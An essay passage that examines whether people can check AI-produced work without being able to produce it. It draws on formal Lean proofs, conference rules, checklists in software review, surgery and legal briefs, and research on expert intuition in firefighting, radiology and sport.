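Tests check particular cases, whereas a proof covers every case. Unlike an ordinary proof, a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how quickly AI has reduced the work of writing one. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading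 AI model can now have their own papers checked this way.

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the function ζ has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros of ζ control how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it.

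The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it.
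- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it.

A computer did nearly all of this. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took under 28 minutes. Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found a spate of them in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

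Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, then checked a proof of it in about a day. Checking a piece of work therefore does not require the ability to produce it. However, the people who vetted the statement were experts, and vetting it was harder than it sounds.

Loeffler's first statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib was right only by luck, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library fills such gaps with arbitrary numbers (1/0, for example, is 0). Loeffler's statement did not exclude 1. If the filler for ζ(1) had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the library's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a trivial reason. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed this problem.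 The filler turned out to be about −0.977, and Mathlib's version now excludes 1.

Someone could notice the gap without being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they had to know that the zeta function ζ has no value at 1 and how Lean treats such points.

A misstatement that makes a theorem false does limited harm, because Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which fails at once because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The more dangerous misstatements are true but weaker than the intended theorem. In OpenAI's mass release of October 2026, 290 papers came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves a lesser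 result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

The Riemann hypothesis also has an unusually short statement. About twenty lines cover the hypothesis and its extension to a larger family of functions, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved with AI, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, the writer at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked a crucial part of those definitions.

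Software has the same problem. In *Automation and Validation*, a consultant who did some work for Amazon's drone programme describes collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof that it would work if two objects flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Even if every step of the proof was right, the drones could still collide when those conditions didn't hold.

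### Correct results that nobody can explain

A computer can confirm a proof that no person understands. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC's public list of submissions for 2027 has 1,665 papers, up from about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years.

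For 2027 the STOC committee is trying out a rule that authors must explain their work on video. The *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in a 20- to 30-minute video and explain the problem, the key ideas of the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC's call for papers also limits each author to five submissions and makes the human authors responsible for what they submit.

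The rule demands less skill than producing the proof would, since an author whose AI model found the proof can study it until they can explain it. The rule also seems fairly easy to get around, because AI can help organise the talk and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. But the committee is asking for an explanation, which no outcome check provides. A researcher who wants to adapt the proof to another problem probably needs that explanation, though someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can do without it.

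### Outcomes that come late, seldom or unclearly

Output in mathematics and software is relatively easy to check, because a computer can often do it within minutes. In much other work, results are too late, too rare or too ambiguous to serve as a check.

Suppose one drug cures 70% of patients with some illness and another cures 60%. A doctor who chooses the worse drug will still see most patients recover, so one patient's recovery is very weak evidence that the choice was right. A trial would need about 350 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Medicine relies on such trials to check outcomes, but they test the drug rather than a doctor's decision to prescribe it. If a patient is older than anyone in the trial and takes two other medicines, someone still has to judge whether the result applies.

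A bridge may stand for decades before a flood shows that it is too weak. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of not happening in the bridge's first 30 years. Waiting for the flood would reveal the weakness too late, so engineers test the design in advance with calculations and simulated loads. These tests cover only the loads that engineers include, so a weak design can pass if they leave out a kind of flood, much as the drone software did.

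A contract's outcome may not show whether it was drafted well. A badly drafted termination clause does no visible harm if the two companies never fall out. If they do fall out and one of them loses in court, the cause may be the clause, the evidence or the advocate. A lawyer can find the flaw before anyone signs by reading the clause and imagining the dispute, but this means judging the work itself rather than its results.

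### Where the expertise goes

Even where outcome checks work well, an expert has to specify what to check for. The more often people can reuse that specification, the more expert time the checks save. For example, experts vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, and a computer can now check any number of attempted proofs against it.

Everyday software changes are less suited to this approach, because each one has new requirements. A FrontierCode task needs 40 hours of work on its criteria. At that rate, the 27 pull requests that Boris Cherny shipped in a day would take more than 1,000 hours. A company should need less time per change, since it has to check only one solution while a benchmark has to grade many different ones, but even an hour each would add up to more than three working days. For work like this, writing the specification may take nearly as much expert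 time as reading the code, unless AI drafts it and the expert only has to correct it.

The knowledge the expert needs also varies. An accountant can specify what a payroll program should pay, and a statistician can specify what a program for calculating medians should return, without being able to write either program. In these cases, checking outcomes requires knowledge of the subject instead of programming skill. The LOG_WARNING criterion, however, depends on knowing how programmers will later change the code, and Cognition got it from people who write and maintain such code.

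Premise 1 therefore fails for errors that someone has thought to specify and a machine can test for, but it holds for errors nobody thought of and for work whose results come too late. If the people who write the specifications lose their skill, the tests may not reveal it, because the cases that would have failed are missing.

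## Checklists and rubrics in place of expertise

When no test or measured result will catch an error, somebody has to read the work. An organisation short of experts might still be able to check it if one expert wrote down what to look for and less skilled people did the reading. A checklist reminds the reader to look for known kinds of error, such as a missing signature or a total that doesn't match its column. A rubric splits a judgement into parts and gives each a score, such as up to ten points for an essay's evidence and up to ten for its structure.

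Checklists and rubrics shift expertise from the reader to whoever writes the items, and how much shifts depends on the wording. "Does the program store passwords securely?" helps only a reader who knows what counts as secure. Anyone who can search a file can answer "Does the code use MD5?" (an old method of scrambling data that no longer protects passwords well), but that question covers only one mistake.

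### Reading with and without a list

In the 1990s, Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, tested three ways of finding faults in requirements, the documents that state what a program should do. They repeated with 18 professional developers an experiment that they and Victor Basili had run with 48 graduate students. Teams of three inspected descriptions of a car's cruise control and of a system that monitors water levels, with two hours for each. The methods were:

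- *Free reading.* Reviewers got a classification of possible faults and no other help.
- *Checklist.* Every reviewer got the same detailed questions, taken from several industrial checklists.
- *Scenarios.* Each reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, and teammates followed different procedures.

Averaging the teams' results gives these shares of the known faults:

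| Method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Free reading | 37% | 26% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

The checklist did not help the students and seems to have hindered the professionals, though there were only six professional teams. One likely reason is that a question like "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" doesn't tell the reader how to find the answer, whereas a scenario gives the steps. Scenarios also gave teammates different things to look for. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. According to Porter's page at the University of Maryland, scenario reviewers were no worse at finding other kinds of defect, and several groups have replicated the experiment with consistent results.

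The students did better than the professionals with every method. They were taking a course in formal methods, and the documents mostly used a formal notation that was rare in industry, so knowing the notation may have mattered more than experience building software, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

Other comparisons are mixed. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), Akinola and Osofisan found that reviewers caught about 43% of defects without a checklist and 35% with one, which was not a significant difference. But in *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues mention a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. They also mention a study by Chong and colleagues of 1,791 checklist questions from 394 students, which found that the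 students could anticipate potential defects and write a relatively good list. This suggests that writing useful items doesn't always take years of practice.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 people, most of them professional software engineers. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It could write a user's password in plain text to an error log, and it used MD5 to protect stored passwords.

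| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

When reviewers were told to look for security problems, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. The paper describes these reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

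Asking reviewers to think about security accounted for nearly all of the improvement. A checklist tailored to the code added little, though a larger study might find a small benefit. Some people said they ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it. One reviewer with a checklist did not know how weak MD5 was and judged it a good choice.

Most people in the first group wrote code every day, so many probably missed the flaws because they were thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code. A prompt can fix that without improving anyone's skills. But the study doesn't show whether a list would help someone who can't read Java. It also doesn't show whether the prompt made reviewers flag sound code more often, because the results count only the two flaws.

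### Three people with a spreadsheet

An organisation can add readers instead of giving one reader a better checklist. In 1999 Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, had students inspect a spreadsheet alone and then in groups of three, using methods from software inspection. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If each student's misses had been independent of the others', three students would have found 95% (1 − 0.37³). They probably missed many of the same errors, and a fourth student might have missed those too.

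The discussion itself contributed little. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reports that Panko's groups gained only by pooling what their members had already found. It also estimates that pooling the work of three students in a later experiment would have corrected 81% of errors. Porter and Votta's teams did not benefit from meetings either, because the meetings lost about as many real faults as they uncovered. Colleagues may have talked some reviewers out of correct findings.

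Careful inspection is also slow. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) recommends that individuals inspect about 100 lines of code an hour, for no more than about an hour at a time. At that pace, a full-time checker with 18 minutes for each of Boris Cherny's 27 pull requests could inspect about 30 lines of each.

### Ticking the boxes in surgery

The best-known checklist outside software is the World Health Organization's list for surgery. The team goes through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results at eight hospitals before and after they introduced the list. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%.

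Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

One explanation is that staff in Ontario completed the form without having the conversation. Hospitals there had to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. This gave them a reason to tick the boxes whether or not staff thought about the checks. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had chosen to take part and had local teams who introduced the checklist to staff. But Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent. The earlier study had no comparison hospitals, so something other than the checklist may have caused part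 of the improvement it found. Even so, a completed form is weak evidence that anyone made the checks.

Surgical teams already know how to do their work. A checklist can remind them to give an antibiotic, but it doesn't enable a layperson to judge an operation.

### Does the case support the point?

A legal brief is a better test of whether a list can replace expertise, because some of the checks on it really do take little skill. In the United States, a brief usually relies on earlier court decisions. For each one, a checker needs to know:

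1. Does the case exist?
2. Does any quotation match the decision?
3. Does the case support the point that the brief makes?

A clerk with access to a legal database can answer the first two questions. The third often requires a lawyer, who can distinguish what the court decided from what it said in passing and judge whether different facts would have changed the result.

AI-assisted briefs contain errors of all three kinds. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. Its entry for Mata v. Avianca, a widely cited New York case from 2023, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

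The legal data company Vaquill counted 2,184 decisions in the database by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 at the end of 2025. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of the other American entries concern people who represented themselves. Some entries record only a warning. The database can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors.

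One Delaware brief shows how an error can get past the first two questions. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the judge, Lori Will, describes how the defendants found fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in a brief that the plaintiffs' lawyer had used AI to revise. The next day the lawyer filed a correction that removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law.

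The corrected brief still cited a real case, Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp., for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a duty to act for a company) almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. Perconti is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle. A clerk would have passed this citation, because the case exists and there was no longer a quotation to compare. A careful layperson who read the decision might have noticed that the principle was missing. The error would have been harder to notice if the court had discussed the principle but decided the case on a narrower ground.

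The lawyer who filed the brief had plenty of legal skill. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed without personally verifying the cases. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

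In another case, one of the lawyers read the drafts in full and generally understood the arguments, but didn't check the quotations or citations because none stood out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas later found many of them defective. A checklist would probably have helped, because a person following one looks up every citation, including those that seem fine.

### What checking a brief costs

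Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency gain from AI creates a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. A clerk who spends five minutes on each could answer the first two questions in two and a half hours. A lawyer who spends 20 minutes reading each case to answer the third needs ten hours. If AI saved eight hours of drafting, the checking would take longer than that, but a careful lawyer who drafts without AI also has to read the 30 cases. With the reading counted on both sides, AI still saves time on searching and writing, unless many of its citations turn out to be useless. The argument that checking cancels the savings is therefore strongest for lawyers who hoped to skip the reading.

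Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), an article for the University of Auckland. A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that it rests on no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on particular parts of a file. Yuvaraj does cite *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study in which AI tools made for law firms gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now more than two years old, and newer ones may do better. But a lawyer who doesn't know which answers are false has to check them all, even if the error rate is much lower.

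*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes what a lawyer can do when AI output takes a lot of work to check. The lawyer can use AI only for the parts of a task that are easy to verify, verify everything even if that means redoing the work, or check what can be checked and accept some risk on the rest. The lawyer may not rely on the output without reviewing it.

Computers may soon take over the clerk's questions. Charlotin has already built an automated reference checker. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and software could do much of that. The person answering the third question would still need legal training. Will writes that under Delaware's rules, lawyers can't delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry to a paralegal or an AI program.

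### Rubrics written by doctors

A rubric that an expert writes for a particular piece of work can bring more expertise to it than a general checklist. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how AI models answer health questions, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A physician might award points for telling a person with chest pain to call an ambulance, and deduct some for recommending a dangerous drug. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then grades each answer against the criteria. Its grades agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' grades agreed with one another.

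This suggests that a grader who isn't a doctor can apply the criteria about as reliably as doctors do. But GPT-4.1 was trained on a lot of medical text, so the result is weak evidence about how well a layperson could apply them. The result also doesn't show that the criteria are complete. If an answer recommends the ambulance but also contains a harmful suggestion the physician didn't anticipate, a grader who looks only at the criteria will give it full marks.

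Writing the criteria also takes a lot of expert time, since each conversation has nearly ten on average. As with tests, the effort is worthwhile when people can reuse the criteria, as OpenAI can with every new model. A clinic whose patients ask new questions every day would probably need more general criteria, which leave more to the grader's judgement.

### Errors that nobody listed

Checklist items mostly come from errors people have already seen, and Porter and Votta describe them as lessons from previous inspections. Their scenarios were more effective than checklists, but left more than half of the faults in the documents unaddressed.

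In Braz and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 33 people who got no security instructions noticed the password in the error log. That person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. The warnings worked much like an item on a checklist, but someone at the bank presumably had to recognise the danger first.

AI makes such checklists harder to keep up to date, because it makes mistakes that people seldom make. In 2022 there was little reason for a citation checklist to start with whether the case existed, since few lawyers invented cases. After Mata v. Avianca that was an obvious question to add, but it doesn't catch a real case cited for a principle it never mentions. In Delaware the opposing lawyers caught the errors in both versions of the brief, but few readers of AI-written work have as much skill or as much reason to look for mistakes.

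## How experts sense that something is wrong

Experienced people sometimes notice an error that no checklist mentions, and may do so before they can say what it is. For example, a nurse feels that a baby is ill, or a programmer distrusts a function, and only then works out why. Premise 2 depends partly on how people acquire these hunches. If they acquire them only by producing work, a checker who has never produced any will miss errors that a practitioner would sense, but if they acquire them by judging a lot of examples, reviewing might work just as well.

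### Matching a pattern and noticing a mismatch

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how commanders of fire crews decide what to do at a burning building. His *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that in over 80% of cases, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew a typical way to deal with it. Klein had expected commanders to choose between two options, but fewer than 12% of cases showed signs of a side-by-side comparison.

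Klein's model of this, the recognition-primed decision model, has roughly four steps:

1. The commander matches the situation to a familiar type. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), this is usually a prototype, not one remembered fire.
2. Along with the match come the cues to watch, plausible goals, the usual response and an expectation of what will happen next.
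3. If events don't fit the expectation, the commander looks for more information and reconsiders.
4. If they do fit, the commander imagines carrying out the usual response, and changes or drops it if it would fail.

A checker's hunch corresponds to the third step. Suppose a reviewer recognises a piece of code as the kind that closes a customer's account. The reviewer expects it to delete the customer's files as well, and if no line does that, the code feels incomplete. The reviewer may need another minute to work out what is missing.

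Chess players depend on the same kind of memory. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman cite an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. They write that players such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find alone, but the others could recognise that the idea was sound once someone led them through it. A word puzzle shows the same difference. Few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it.

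People with good hunches often can't explain them. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before the babies' blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular incidents with the nurses. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers used them to create a training programme for new staff. An organisation can therefore sometimes turn experts' hunches into a list of cues that novices can learn.

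### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked for several years with Klein, who had spent much of his own career on cases where it goes right. They mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only in an environment regular enough that some cues reliably predict some outcomes, and only after prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback.

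Burning buildings are regular in this sense, because there are very likely early signs before one collapses. Share prices aren't, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so passed on the disease he was predicting.

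Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a bad hunch feels like a good one. Experts can also meet the conditions for one part of their job but not another. For example, auditors who judge accounts receivable well may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, a senior engineer may reliably sense whether a function will crash but not whether it is secure.

Neither condition requires producing anything. Kahneman and Klein cite James Shanteau's review of professions in which experienced people really are experts. The review includes chess masters and test pilots, who perform the activity themselves, but also livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, who mostly judge things they didn't produce. On this account, expertise depends on whether practice comes with feedback. Producers often get better feedback. A programmer who makes a mistake usually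 sees the program fail within minutes, while a reviewer who approves the same mistake may hear about it months later or never.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Some of the best measurements of hunches come from radiologists, because experimenters can show them an image too briefly for them to search it. In Evans, Haygood and colleagues' *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), radiologists saw a mammogram for half a second. They then rated how normal it looked on a scale from 0 to 100 and marked on an outline where they thought the abnormality was.

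When experts glimpsed an image of a single breast, they told abnormal from normal with a d′ of 1.16. A reader with that d′ who was equally accurate on abnormal and normal images would flag 72% of the abnormal images and 28% of the normal ones. But the experts could not locate the abnormality. In the experiment with pairs of breasts, they marked the right place at most 21% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

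The reason seems to be that some of the signal lies outside the tumour. The radiologists still did better than chance (d′ = 0.59) when they had to tell a normal breast from the healthy-looking breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They could even get a little information from a lesion-free patch about an eighth the size of a breast (d′ between 0.33 and 0.40). Evans and colleagues found no evidence that the radiologists were judging breast density. Performance hardly changed when the images kept only their fine detail, but d′ fell to 0.26 when they kept only their coarse structure. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to mammograms that doctors had reported as normal, from women who later turned out to have cancer.

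Untrained people can't do this. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, they did no better than chance even with unlimited time to look, so the difference comes from learning, not speed.

A glimpse alone is far too weak a basis for any decision. Cancer is present in about 30 of every 10,000 screening mammograms. If the figures above applied to screening, a reader working from glimpses would flag about 22 of those 30 women and about 2,800 of the healthy ones. Radiologists who examine the images properly miss 20–30% of cancers but recall only about a tenth of women for further tests.

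The impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice. Only 13 reached 0.6, the paper's minimum for reliability, on a scale where 1 means that a radiologist's two sets of ratings agree perfectly. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

A first impression is more useful as a reason to look harder than as a verdict. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites eye-tracking work in which radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram, while less experienced colleagues have to examine most of an image to find a lesion. An employer who gives reviewers too little time may therefore lose most of the value of their hunches, because the reviewers will sense that something is wrong but not have time to find it.

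### Learning from labelled examples

Radiologists learn to recognise tumours without producing them. They look at images, decide what they show and sometimes find out whether they were right. This counts against the claim, in one version of premise 2, that people can judge only the kinds of thing they have made.

Several experiments have tested a minimal form of this practice. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) showed 15 untrained people mammograms over nine sessions, with each image's category as the only feedback. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 had higher sensitivity (d′) for every category when they saw each image for half a second, including mammograms with no visible lesion.

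Novices can learn to locate abnormalities too. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), novices chose which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour and pointed to it. After four sessions they had improved, including on X-rays they had never seen. Their improvement on these new X-rays was similar whether they had practised on 30 images six times or 60 images three times.

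These people improved after only hours on the task, though they may not have matched radiologists. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* lists similar rapid gains in dermatology and in the study of tissue and cells.

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed pigeons microscope images of breast tissue on a touchscreen. The birds pecked one coloured button for "benign" and another for "malignant", and got a food pellet when they were right. Over 15 days of 144 trials each, their accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to about 85%. They then scored 85% on slides they had never seen and 87% on familiar ones, so they hadn't simply memorised the answers.

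The birds did worse with mammograms. Four of them reached about 72% on new images at detecting tiny calcium deposits, which can indicate cancer. Another four had to classify lumps as benign or malignant, which is hard even for radiologists. After 80 days, two of them had reached about 80% on the training images and two about 60%, but on new images the group scored 50% at first and 44% over the next four days, because they had only memorised the training images. Each had trained on just 20 lumps, so the failure may reflect too few examples as well as the difficulty of the task.

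Pigeons have never prepared a slide or read a textbook, and they can't know what cancer is, so their success shows that labelled examples and quick feedback are enough for some visual judgements. But the task was narrow. Someone had already selected and cropped clear examples, half of which were malignant, and there were only two possible answers. A pathologist also has to decide which part of a slide to examine, notice diseases nobody asked about and explain the conclusion to a surgeon.

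Ordinary medical training often lacks what made these experiments work. According to *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trainee doctors typically learn to read X-rays by rules, usually without grouped examples or immediate answers. In screening, a radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms will see about three cancers and may not learn of a missed one for years. A training program can use a set of images in which half show cancer and give the answer after each one.

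However, radiology is a complicated case to use against premise 2. Radiologists don't produce tumours, but they do produce diagnoses, and so does AI when it takes over part of their job. To judge whether an AI system has read a scan correctly, a radiologist largely has to read the scan. In this kind of work, production and checking use nearly the same skill, so practising one also develops the other.

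The practice changes if the AI system's answer appears first. The people and pigeons in these experiments had to commit to an answer before learning the correct one. A doctor who sees "malignant" on the screen and agrees has not committed to an answer first, even after looking at the same image. The AI system's label is also sometimes wrong, unlike the experimenter's. Whether doctors lose the skill this way bears on premise 3, and researchers have studied it in colonoscopy. For premise 2, the experiments suggest that practice in judging can replace practice in making, as long as the learner judges first and is told the correct answer soon afterwards.

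### Players, coaches and journalists

The best-known evidence that doing something adds to what people learn by watching it comes from sport. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten players from the Italian professional league with ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The expert watchers saw about as much basketball each week as the players did, roughly seven or eight hours.

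Everyone watched films of a professional taking free throws, half of which went in. Each film stopped at one of ten points, from 0.43 to 1.62 seconds after the start, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the shooter's hand at about 0.78 seconds. The last column below gives the share of "in" or "out" answers that were right, calculated from the group averages.

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they gave an answer |
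|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists had watched a great deal of basketball, but they were right only about as often as the novices. They also seem to have been more willing to guess, though the difference in wrong answers between them and the novices could be chance. The players were already more accurate than both groups before the ball was released, when the only information came from the shooter's body.

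Researchers ran a second experiment to find out why. A magnetic pulse to the brain's motor area makes muscles twitch, and a stronger twitch means the area is more active. When the film stopped as the ball left the shooter's hand, the players' hand muscles twitched more strongly for shots that were going to miss than for those going in. The other groups' muscles showed no such difference. At that moment, the angle of the little finger was the only measured difference between the shooter's good and bad shots. The players seem to have read the movement partly through their own ability to make it.

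This comparison can't rule out that people who read movement well are more likely to become professionals. A follow-up, *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball* (2011), addresses this better because it assigned teenagers to different training. Those who practised serving got better at predicting a serve from the server's body, while those who practised by watching improved only at predicting it from the ball's flight. The evidence for premise 2 is therefore quite good for this kind of judgement.

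The basketball study is less informative about whether past ability is enough. Aglioti and colleagues describe the watchers as having no direct motor expertise in basketball, but the coaches among them had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier. If the coaches predicted as badly as the journalists, their earlier skill had either faded or never been high enough. The published averages combine the two groups, so we can't tell whether they did.

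Experience in doing a task may also bias people's judgement of it. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes research in which expert players were less accurate than novices at predicting their own missed shots, apparently because they leaned towards expecting success. This bias can't explain the basketball study's result, since half of the shots in that study missed and the players were seldom wrong. But it is a reason for programmers to have someone else review their code too.

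It is less clear what this means for intellectual work. The players were better than the watchers at predicting a result from the first part of a movement, in less than a second. In the longest films, where the ball was very near the basket, the watchers were as accurate as the players. Checking finished work is more like watching those longest films, since a person who reviews a contract has the whole text and can reread it, although the contract's result may be years away.

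The players also drew on knowledge of their own bodies, which a viewer can't get from a film. The knowledge behind a program is mostly on the page or in books, so a reader has a better chance of learning it. Writing code may still teach something similar to what the players knew. Someone who has often written code that saves files will expect it to handle a full disk, because leaving that step out once caused them trouble. A reader could learn to expect that step from bug reports, but the basketball and volleyball studies don't show whether learning it that way would take longer or work less well.

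### Hunches about AI errors

Today's experienced checkers learned their patterns mostly from human work, and some of those patterns probably don't apply to AI. People who reason carelessly are often careless about names, layout and grammar too, so a checker can get a general impression of trouble from parts of the work that contain no error, much as readers did with the mammograms. AI models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so much of that signal disappears.

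Kahneman and Klein observe that people's confidence often depends on how coherent the evidence is, not how good it is. This fits the well-presented but weaker AI proposals in *IdeaTaste* and the defective citations that the Kansas lawyer read without suspicion, since a fluent brief can still be coherent when it cites a false authority.

Hunches about what sound work contains should carry over better to AI output. The reviewer who expects an account-closing program to delete the customer's files will notice if it doesn't, whether a colleague or an AI model wrote it. The security engineer at Anthropic who recognised one of Claude's proposals as clever but dangerous presumably drew on experience with people's proposals. But this is one reported success, and nobody can report the dangerous proposals that seemed fine to them, so interviews can't establish how often such hunches work.

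Klein thinks real experts can recognise when a case is unlike anything they have seen, as good physicians do when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. Kahneman worries about professionals who apply knowledge from one task to another without noticing the change. Klein's experts could notice AI errors that look strange, but Kahneman's professionals would miss errors that look like competent human work.

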